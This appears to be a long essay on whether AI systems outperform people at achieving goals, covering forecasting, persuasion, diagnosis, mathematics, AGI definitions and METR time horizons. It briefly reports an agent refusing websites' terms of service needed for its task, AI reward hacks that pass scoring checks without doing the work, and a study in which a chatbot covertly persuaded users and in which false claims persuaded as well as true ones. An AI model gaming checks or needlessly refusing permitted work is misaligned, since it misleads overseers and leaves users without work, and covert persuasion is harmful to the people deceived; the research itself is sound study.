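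The argument from speed is safer. Suppose a machine thought no better than a good business analyst but 100 times as fast (a made-up figure). It would get through a 40-hour week of reading and planning in 24 minutes, and the owner could run many copies at once. But it would still have to wait two weeks to find out how many candles had sold. Faster thinking therefore helps less when a goal depends more on waiting for results than on thought. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan similarly argues that the hard part of developing a treatment is the clinical trials, which often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years.

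### Goals with a low ceiling

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also of Princeton, argue that there are relatively few real-world tasks on which human limitations matter as much as they do in chess. On many others, they say, people are already close to the best possible performance, because much of the error comes from randomness in the events themselves. They give two testable examples, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

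The *Brier score*, a common measure of forecasting, makes the idea of irreducible error exact. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the true chance of the event is p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The term p(1 − p) remains no matter how good the forecaster is. For an event with a 70% chance, it is 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22, so knowing the exact probability would improve the expected score by only 0.01.

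But p depends on what can be known. An election may look like a 70% chance to everyone who reads the polls, while someone who understands the voters better could correctly say 95%. The term p(1 − p) would then fall from 0.21 to about 0.05. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that on geopolitical questions, little of this extra knowledge is available to anyone.

### Forecasting

The forecasting prediction has held so far, but only just. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals finished ahead by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is indistinguishable from luck (p = 0.935). Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

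Results from other contests are similar. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically level with skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. People took the first two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, and a bot from Preseen, a company de Neufville works with, came third. In late August a different bot was leading the summer cup, and AI agents held five of the top ten places.

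If AI forecasters match humans, they could have reached the highest achievable accuracy, or they could still be improving and go on to surpass humans. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* estimates where that maximum might be, on a scale where an average person scores 0, the best AI forecaster 30, professionals 35 and a perfect forecaster about 100. Some of these figures are rough estimates. The post assumes that AI will improve on the best human forecasters by as much as in one of three earlier comparisons. The maximum is 56 if the gain matches that of prediction markets over simple statistical models, 65 if it matches that of Samotsvety, an unusually strong team, over ordinary professionals, and 85 if it matches that of chess programs over grandmasters.

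Even these scores would make a modest difference to forecasts. Suppose a prediction market puts an event at 50%, and the event happens. Forecasters who scored 56, 65 and 85 would have said 54%, 56% and 62% on average. The post's author is about 70% confident that AI will go well beyond the best people. If it does, Narayanan and Kapoor will be wrong about which forecasts better, but they could still be right that the margin is small.

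AI already has a large advantage in cost and speed. Astral Codex Ten asked one AI forecaster how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It read more than 200 sources and gave an answer of 7% in five minutes, for $8. A skilled human forecaster gave 5–10%, depending on the wording. Hiring a team of such forecasters to research a question can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. An AI forecaster that was only as accurate as the professionals would therefore do far better than them at a goal like "check the odds on every decision this company makes".

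### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it in a text chat with an AI or a human persuader, and rate it again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic. The debaters in the study had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the policies, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Many later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

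| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament for laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came from volume. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. Across groups, persuaders who made more checkable claims shifted opinions further, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. So the AI hadn't found arguments that no person could make. It still achieved the goal better, and speed counts as part of a system's ability. But the result would probably not carry over to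 settings where everyone has to talk at the same pace.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the AI could change what people do. After a chat with either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Giving away part of £1 goes only very slightly against a person's own interest, so this barely tests what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. The effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy chats, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

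The researchers in these experiments paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a persuader has to wait for an opening. They built a chatbot with web search and other everyday features, and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for whatever they liked. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

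The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the policy were on a ballot, these would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The main difficulty was that the topic seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen any mention of a basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group still never came across the subject.

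To change an electorate's mind, a persuader has to get people's attention and then convince them. The AI did very well at convincing people but could do little to get their attention. This is a low ceiling on performance like those Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but it comes from how people spend their time rather than from randomness. Velez and colleagues did not test human persuaders under the same restrictions, so their result doesn't establish that people would have done better.

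### Diagnosis and mathematics

Medical diagnosis was one of AI's clearest successes in 2026. In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, published in October, Microsoft AI reports a study in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for doctors with access to reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

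The conditions favoured the AI somewhat. In practice, a generalist facing one of the hardest cases would often send the patient to a specialist, and simulated cases leave out the physical examination and the work of getting a frightened person to describe their symptoms. Even so, a gap of 33 points on ordinary cases is hard to reconcile with the idea that trained people are close to the limit at most real-world thinking tasks.

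In mathematics, the human baseline is decades of attempts by the world's best specialists. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, with a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page counterexample by one of its Claude models that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about linear operators that had been open for decades.

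Some of these comparisons are less clear-cut than they look. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that in November a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found while working with Claude, and that people working without AI announced a proof of the more general version on the same day. Laboratories publish the problems their models solve, so outsiders can't work out how often the models fail.

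Mathematics also suits machines unusually well. The problem is fixed in advance, a computer can check the proof, and a wrong attempt wastes only computing time. This makes it more like chess than like running a shop, and Narayanan and Kapoor always accepted that AI could far outperform humans at tasks like chess.

### Goals without comparable evidence

All the results above concern goals a system can pursue through text or on a computer. There is much less evidence about physical work. Driving is the main exception, and in 2024 Shapira estimated that Waymo's driverless taxis were roughly ten times safer than human drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area. But a car has only a few controls, and engineers had spent many years on that one task. Plumbing, nursing, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and repairing old machinery have no comparisons as careful as those for persuasion or diagnosis, and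 Andon Labs' agents still employ people to stock the shelves.

They are also missing for goals that take years or depend on long relationships, such as raising a child, leading a large organization or negotiating the end of a war. The persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were strangers to the people they wrote to, and the researchers note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the persuaders they tested. If goals are weighted by how people spend their lives, physical and long-term goals make up a large part of the total, so an AI could outperform people in every comparison so far and still have a lower average.

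### From special-purpose circuits to general computers

Separate systems could each do well at one goal without any single system doing well at them all. Shapira argues for a single system by analogy with computers. The arcade game *Breakout* came out in 1976 on circuits designed for that game alone. Today microwave ovens, electric toothbrushes and video games all run software on general-purpose chips, because their functions all turned out to be kinds of information processing. Shapira argues that playing chess, driving and running a shop are likewise all ways of steering towards an outcome, so one design will replace the many specialised ones.

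The analogy between general computers and general agents is weakest in suggesting that an agent would pursue every goal "effectively". In computing, universality is a theorem, so a general computer can run exactly the same game of *Breakout* as the original circuit. No theorem guarantees that a system that accepts every goal will pursue each one as well as a specialist would, so a general agent may accept the goal of running a shop but run it badly.

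A computer engineer who replied to Shapira in 2023 argued that manufacturers put general-purpose chips in ovens because the components almost never fail, so the extra computing steps do no harm. AI models do fail, the engineer said, and in ways that are hard to trace. The engineer expected careful designers to strip a general model down to the one task, restrict its inputs and add a safeguard outside its control, such as the fuse that cuts a water heater's power if its controller goes wrong. Shapira saw no reason to expect general AI to contain an unreliable component, and thought a goal-complete driver would do better than a narrow one.

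Current systems support the engineer. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies released over about two years. AI as Normal Technology reports that accuracy rose dramatically in that time, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy may succeed every time on 70% of its tasks, or it may fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. A shop owner could make good use of the first agent but couldn't safely give the second unsupervised access to the bank account. Narayanan concludes that for now an agent can be general-purpose, automated or trusted with high stakes, but only two of these at once. That conclusion covers only present agents, though, and people show that a general system can be reliable enough to run shops and fly planes.

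General systems can also be less efficient than specialized ones. Bitcoin miners use chips that can do nothing else, because a general processor would waste electricity. Shapira accepts such cases, but expects a goal-complete AI to design specialized hardware when that is worthwhile. People do the same when they build a calculator instead of getting better at long division. A general system doesn't have to be the best at every step if it can make or hire something that is.

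There is already some evidence that one kind of system can do very different things. The AI persuaders were general models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI that the researchers simply instructed to persuade. Most AI forecasters are general models with a research procedure added, and the counterexample to the invariant subspace problem came from a Claude model. Deep Blue, by contrast, could not play checkers. But the persuasion, forecasting and mathematics results each used different instructions and tools, and often a different model.

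### One agent or many services

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that a single general agent may be unnecessary. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a large collection of AI services that each do a bounded task, such as translating a text, designing a machine or diagnosing an illness, and then stop. Some of the services develop new ones, so the collection as a whole can come to cover any task a general agent could do, without any one system pursuing long-term goals of its own.

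The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that only give advice will lose out to systems that act. An adviser must wait for a person to approve each step, so a system that acts for itself will be faster. Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose what to look up, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem. Coding agents in 2026 fit this description, since they run their own tests and use the results to correct their mistakes. Such agents are compatible with Drexler's view if each has a limited task.

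The distinction between a single system and a collection of services matters less than it seems when judging whether a mapper could outperform people. A mapper is defined only by its inputs and outputs, so a collection of services counts as one system if a dispatcher takes in the goal and assigns the work. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people achieve 70% of their goals, the right service achieves 90%, and the dispatcher picks the right service for 85% of goals, with the collection failing on the rest. The collection then achieves about 77% of the goals (0.85 × 0.9), which is more than people do.

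But many goals need several services in a row. Running a shop, for example, requires choosing the stock, setting the prices, hiring the staff and keeping the accounts. If each of the four services works 90% of the time and any failure ruins the result, the shop succeeds about 66% of the time (0.9^4), even with a perfect dispatcher, and people outperform the collection again. The collection can recover if something notices that a step has failed and repeats it. If the failures are independent and the system detects them all, one retry raises each step's success rate to 99% and the shop's to about 96%. But whatever keeps track of the goal, checks each result and decides what to try next is acting as an agent.

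## Choosing the goals and the humans to compare with

Comparisons so far have tested AI against very different people, from random laypeople to the world's best mathematicians. The choice matters a lot. In the persuasion experiments, the AI's lead over coached debaters was half its lead over laypeople. Anyone making an estimate also has to choose the goals, the resources each side gets and what counts as success. It is best to fix all of these before testing, because someone who picks them afterwards can get almost any answer.

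### Which goals

Most attempts to list suitable goals come from debates about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), usually meaning an AI roughly as capable as people at most things. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine definitions. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", which gives little weight to things people do unpaid, such as raising their own children. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. Morris and colleagues reply that failing some of these may show that a system isn't an AGI, but that it is unclear whether passing all five would show that it is one.

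Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft AI, suggested giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million within several months. The shop agent Luna also started with $100,000. Of these proposals, Suleyman's comes closest to testing a goal-to-action mapper, but it tests only one goal, and a system that is good at making money could be bad at everything else.

Drawing goals at random from a stated pool is fairer. If an AI and a group of people each try 100 such goals once, luck alone could shift the difference between their success rates by up to about 14 percentage points in either direction (a 95% margin). Testing four times as many goals would halve that margin.

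A comparison can mislead if the tester selected its goals for some other purpose. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five AI models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also dropped questions that fewer than three out of four people could answer, and others that were ambiguous or faulty. People were right 80.3% of the time on the 315 candidate questions and 90.8% on the 136 that remained. These filters make sense for finding simple questions that AI gets wrong, but they bias any comparison in favour of people.

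A tester could also favour either people or models by changing the share of questions about images. Among the candidate questions, people did best on those about images and worst on mathematics and logic, while the models did best on mathematics and worst on images.

### Which people

Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who already have the relevant skill, so they would judge its English writing against that of people fluent in English. Google DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes a broader comparison group, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The two groups set very different standards for skills that few people practise. A weak club chess player can beat most adults but would rank near the bottom among club players.

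It also matters whether the AI is compared with the same people on every goal. Burnell and colleagues would score a system on ten mental faculties and check whether it beats the median person on each. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten (½ to the tenth power). The true share is higher, though still far below half, because people who are good at one kind of mental test tend to be good at others. A system slightly better than the median at everything would therefore be more versatile than most people, even though nearly half of people would beat it on any given faculty.

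Beating the best person in the world is a much harder standard. It is also less stable, because the top score in a sample tends to rise as the sample grows and depends partly on luck. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the maximum because a maximum's margin of error is hard to estimate.

For someone with a goal, the most useful comparison is usually between the mapper and whoever would otherwise do the job. That means a working bookkeeper for keeping accounts, and perhaps a whole company for designing a car.

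### Tools, time and money

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI as a complete system, with its built-in tools, and giving people the same tools. This can change what a test measures, since a history quiz no longer tests memory if both sides can search the web. That is a problem for studying memory, but not for finding out whether the goal gets achieved. Kelly and colleagues instead gave the models no tools and the people only pen and paper or a plain notepad.

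Computing costs also vary enormously between agents, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that existing evaluations often fail to account for this. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours could have used up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous running. They would look fast if measured by calendar time but slow if measured by total hours worked.

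For most practical goals, it makes sense to give the person and the AI the same deadline and total budget. If a person would charge $2,000 for a week's work, the AI should also get a week, and its computing, purchases and hired help should cost no more than $2,000. The test can't equalize working hours as well, because people and machines work at different speeds and prices.

### Rating a system by how long the experts get

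In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed treating AGI as a matter of degree, measured in human working time. Suppose that human experts get a fixed time, t, for each task. A system that does better than most of them at most kinds of cognitive task is a *t-AGI*. A one-second AGI would have to beat experts at recognizing objects in a picture, a one-hour AGI at taking exams or diagnosing patients, a one-day AGI at negotiating business deals, and a one-month AGI at founding a start-up. Ngo thought a one-year AGI would need to beat people at basically everything, since longer projects can almost always be split into shorter ones.

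The table uses made-up scores to show how the verdict on one system can change when only the time available to the experts varies. The system does each task once.

| Task | System | Median expert with 1 hour | Median expert with 1 day | Median expert with 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an accounting program | 80 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Plan a shop's first year | 60 | 40 | 55 | 75 |
| Assess a 200-page lease | 35 | 30 | 50 | 55 |
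| Tasks on which the system is ahead | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

If these three tasks represented all cognitive work, the system would be a one-hour AGI and a one-day AGI, but not a one-month AGI. Two people could therefore accept every score and still disagree about whether it "beats experts", because one is thinking of an afternoon of consulting work and the other of a month-long project.

In 2023 Ngo rated the systems of the time as one-second AGIs and close to being one-minute AGIs, and used the framework to make predictions for specific dates. Ngo also extended the framework to groups, defining a (t, n)-AGI as one that beats any group of n people working together for time t. This definition distinguishes beating a car designer from beating Toyota.

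The framework leaves some choices to the tester. "Most" tasks could mean 51% or 95%, and someone has to list the tasks. Time t can mean hours of work or calendar time, which are very different for a shopkeeper who waits two weeks to see how the candles sell. Ngo also leaves open how much computing power the AI may use, arguing that a system that can do a task at all will almost always be able to do it with a negligible share of the world's computing power. That may be right, but even that share could cost more than a small shop earns.

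More time usually helps experts, so a system that beats experts given a day should also beat experts given an hour at the same task. But this doesn't hold across tasks. AI agents in late 2026 can finish many programming tasks that take a skilled person a day, yet the best models still make mistakes on Kelly and colleagues' questions, which typically take people about a minute. A single value of t doesn't describe such a system well.

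### Levels of performance

Morris and colleagues' framework rates a system's performance separately from its breadth. An *Emerging* system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. *Competent*, *Expert* and *Virtuoso* (renamed "Exceptional" in 2025) systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a *Superhuman* system outperforms everyone. A general system's rating is the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI because they were Competent at short essays and simple code but not at most tasks.

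Morris and colleagues left the list of tasks to a future benchmark, so a real system's level was partly a matter of opinion. The ratings are also a weak guide to performance on goals that combine several kinds of task. A system that is Competent at 60% of task types and useless at the rest counts as Competent AGI, but if a goal needs four task types picked at random, the system is Competent at all four only about 13% of the time (0.6^4).

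Burnell and colleagues' framework comes closer to an actual test. It lists ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, knowledge of one's own thinking, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give each system private tasks, so that it can't have seen the answers in training, and plot its results against those of the human sample. The published profiles show hypothetical systems, and good tests for learning, attention and social cognition are still scarce.

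Even a complete profile would not show that a system achieves goals. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system tends to do from what it can do, and they consider tests on real workflows essential before deployment. An agent could plan an excellent sales campaign and then, like GPT-6.2 Astra in Andon Labs' contest, refuse to accept the terms of service of the websites it needs.

### A list of abilities

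*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which human test scores rise and fall together. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI.

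| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

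In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models, so the 57% is the score of a system now well behind the best.

Adding up the ability scores assumes that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead uses an adjustable exponent, so that a severe weakness can count for more. The averaging method can greatly change the result. For instance, the geometric mean of GPT-5's ten scores is zero because one of them is zero.

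The better method for predicting success at goals depends on whether anything can replace the missing ability. A shop agent that can't store new memories will forget which supplier delivered late, and even great skill at mathematics won't make up for that. But if it keeps notes in a file and reads them every morning, it may manage quite well. This is another reason to test the whole system rather than the model alone.

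Very little of the score concerns acting on goals. Planning is one of five parts of on-the-spot reasoning, which is worth only 10% of the score. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude physical skills and economically valuable specialized know-how, and they don't present the score as a prediction of automation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that such definitions leave out autonomous agency and don't state whether performing well when prompted is enough. For example, a system could answer every question it is given but reorder the candles only when someone asks.

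### Degrees of generality

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) find the division into narrow and general systems too coarse, so they rate generality on a scale from G.0 (can do nothing) to G.5 (can do the whole range of human cognitive tasks). AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, gets G.1 because it has mastered a single task. A Waymo taxi gets G.2 for doing a set of closely related tasks, and ChatGPT-3.5 gets G.3 for working in several quite different fields. G.4 requires success in most fields of human thought.

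Unlike the approaches above, this one has a separate scale for goals, called *goal complexity*. At GC.1, an agent pursues one simple goal directly. At GC.4, it breaks a goal into many sub-goals that it has to balance and put in order. At GC.5, it can also generate its own goals, which a goal-to-action mapper doesn't need to do. Two other scales cover how independently an agent acts and how much it can affect its surroundings.

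Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) with tools gets GC.4 for goal complexity and G.3 for generality, but those ratings don't show that it could handle complex goals in every field where it was useful. A system that could manage a complicated drive across town, translate letters and write poems would rate well on both scales, but might fail at any complex goal other than driving. A tester has to measure complexity and breadth together, by setting complex goals in many fields. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also assign the ratings by judgement, with no required success rate and no specified group of people to compare with, so the scales are better for describing an agent than for deciding whether it outperforms anyone.

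### Succeeding once or every time

Kelly and colleagues' results show how much scores depend on how success is defined. They arranged 544 questions into 136 families of four closely related versions and asked 18 models each question six times. The ordinary score is the share of individual answers that are correct. Their strictest score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of a family's four questions four times.

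This rule heavily penalizes occasional mistakes. If a model gets a question right in five of its six tries, its single-try score is 83%, but the chance that four tries picked at random from the six are all correct is 1/3. If the model gets five of six tries right on each of the four questions in a family, the chance that all 16 picked tries are correct is (1/3)^4, or about 1%.

| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries |
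|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

These five models average about 97% on a single try and 86% when all 16 tries have to be right. The stricter measure also shows larger differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on all 16.

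If mistakes were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 in a row right only about 60% of the time. The real figure is higher because many mistakes are on the same questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right only on some tries.

The study can't establish that people are more reliable than the models, because each person answered only one version from each family, and only once. If people's mistakes were independent, someone who is right 90.8% of the time would get 16 in a row about 21% of the time. If anyone who got one version right always got the others right too, the figure would be about 91%. The models' 86% could therefore be far better than human consistency or slightly worse.

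The questions also involve no tools and no sequence of actions, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. So the exact figures are weak evidence of how well an agent would run a shop, although one that checks its stock from photographs would need to count objects correctly.

The number of successes to require depends on the goal. One is enough when someone can easily recognize it and the failures do no harm. For example, a mathematician who can check proofs by computer needs only one correct proof, however many attempts failed before it. For other goals, such as paying staff, where a single missed payday can do lasting damage, both the system and the people it is compared with should have to succeed repeatedly.

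### A specification to start from

The following specification suits a test of whether a mapper outperforms people across a wide range of goals. The numbers are suggestions, and a tester with less money could use fewer goals and accept a wider margin of error.

| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
| Goals | Ask 1,000 adults, chosen to represent the population, what they would like a capable helper to achieve for them in the next year. Draw 400 of their goals at random, including physical ones. |
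| Weights | Count each goal equally, since common goals will come up more often in the draw. Publish results by type of goal, so that readers can apply their own weights. |
| People | For each goal, recruit five people who do that kind of thing for a living, or who have done it before if nobody does it for a living. Choose them before testing and use their average success rate. |
| Budget | Give both sides the same deadline, money and access to tools. Wages, computing and hired help all come out of the budget. |
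| Success rule | Have the person who set the goal write down in advance what would count as success. Use judges who don't know which side did the work. If failures are harmless and success is cheap to check, one success within the budget is enough. Otherwise, require success on four versions of the goal. |
| Result | Conclude that the AI outperforms people if its success rate is more than 7 points higher, which is roughly the margin of error with 400 goals. List the types of goal on which it does worse. |

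## Measuring ability by how long tasks take people

The best-known measurements of AI agents cover a much narrower range of goals than that specification. They come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, which rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. An AI's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure in March 2025 and credited Ngo with the idea of rating AI in human working time. Ngo's t-AGI has to beat experts who get time t, whereas a time horizon uses people only to measure how hard the tasks are, without comparing the AI's results with theirs.

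### Timing people and testing AIs

METR starts with a collection of tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The original collection had 170 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, a person picks the shell script from a list of four file names, which takes about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Getting a tool for testing trading strategies to run many times faster takes eight hours, and the longest task takes 30 hours.

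Next, METR hires people with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If two people take one hour and four hours, for example, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. When a task has no usable times, METR uses an expert's estimate.

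Each AI then attempts every task several times (eight in the original study, six now), and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for *reward hacks*, in which an AI gets a passing score without doing the task as intended.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each AI's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the AI's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The values of h and β are the ones that best match the AI's passes and failures. When t equals h, the logarithm is 0 and the chance of success is one half. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from 20 hours to 40.

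### Reading off the 50% and 80% points

Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling (both figures are made up). The curve gives these chances of success:

| Human time for the task | Chance that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5 hours | 86% |
| 10 hours | 77% |
| 20 hours | 65% |
| 40 hours | 50% |
| 80 hours | 35% |
| 160 hours | 23% |

The *80% horizon* is the length of task at which the chance of success is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, and each halving of the task's length adds 0.6 to the log odds, so reaching the 80% horizon from the 50% horizon takes 1.39 / 0.6, or about 2.3, halvings. Halving 40 hours 2.3 times leaves about 8 hours. So we could say the same AI handles a week's work or a day's work, depending on how often it has to succeed. This slope is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six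 times shorter than 50% horizons.

Someone who wants an agent to pay the staff every month needs a success rate much higher than 80%. The made-up curve puts the 99% horizon at about 12 minutes, but that figure depends heavily on the choice of curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a curve in which an AI has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task takes a person, so its success rate has a half-life. With the same 50% horizon of 40 hours, this curve puts the 80% horizon at about 13 hours and the 99% horizon at about 35 minutes. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits both kinds of curve to AIs' results on mathematics problems that people solve by writing programs. The two curves rank the AIs in much the same order and give horizons of similar size, so those data give little reason to prefer either.

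METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring them would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Even the 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve, which has only two adjustable numbers and so can't fit the easy and hard tasks independently. METR (2026) warns that getting better at hard tasks can therefore lower an AI's 80% horizon. Suppose the AI in the example starts to complete a few more very long tasks while doing no worse on the rest, and the best fit moves to a 50% horizon of 48 hours with a slope of 0.5. Its 80% horizon then falls from 8 hours to 7.

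### What a horizon does not mean

The hours in a 40-hour horizon measure how hard a task is for a person, not how long the AI can run. METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent could also run for a week and fail at something that takes a person an hour. The 88 hours that OpenAI's agents spent on the Navier–Stokes problem are a running time, so they don't measure a horizon. METR would also struggle to put such a problem on its scale, because it normally gets a task's length from people who have already done it.

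A tester also can't make a long task by combining short ones. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could do them at the same time. A typical long task by METR's definition is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

An AI tends to succeed consistently at some tasks as long as its horizon and fail consistently at others, rather than having an even chance at each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports the same pattern across 26 AIs. An AI's attempts at a task all had the same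 result 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each attempt were an independent draw with the chance given by the curve. This consistency is better for a user than unpredictable failure, but the horizon doesn't identify which tasks the AI will fail.

People often fail at the longer tasks too. In the original study, 286 of 558 human attempts at them succeeded, or about 51%. An AI that completes half the tasks of a given length is therefore not necessarily doing worse than the people who were timed.

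### From two seconds to a working week

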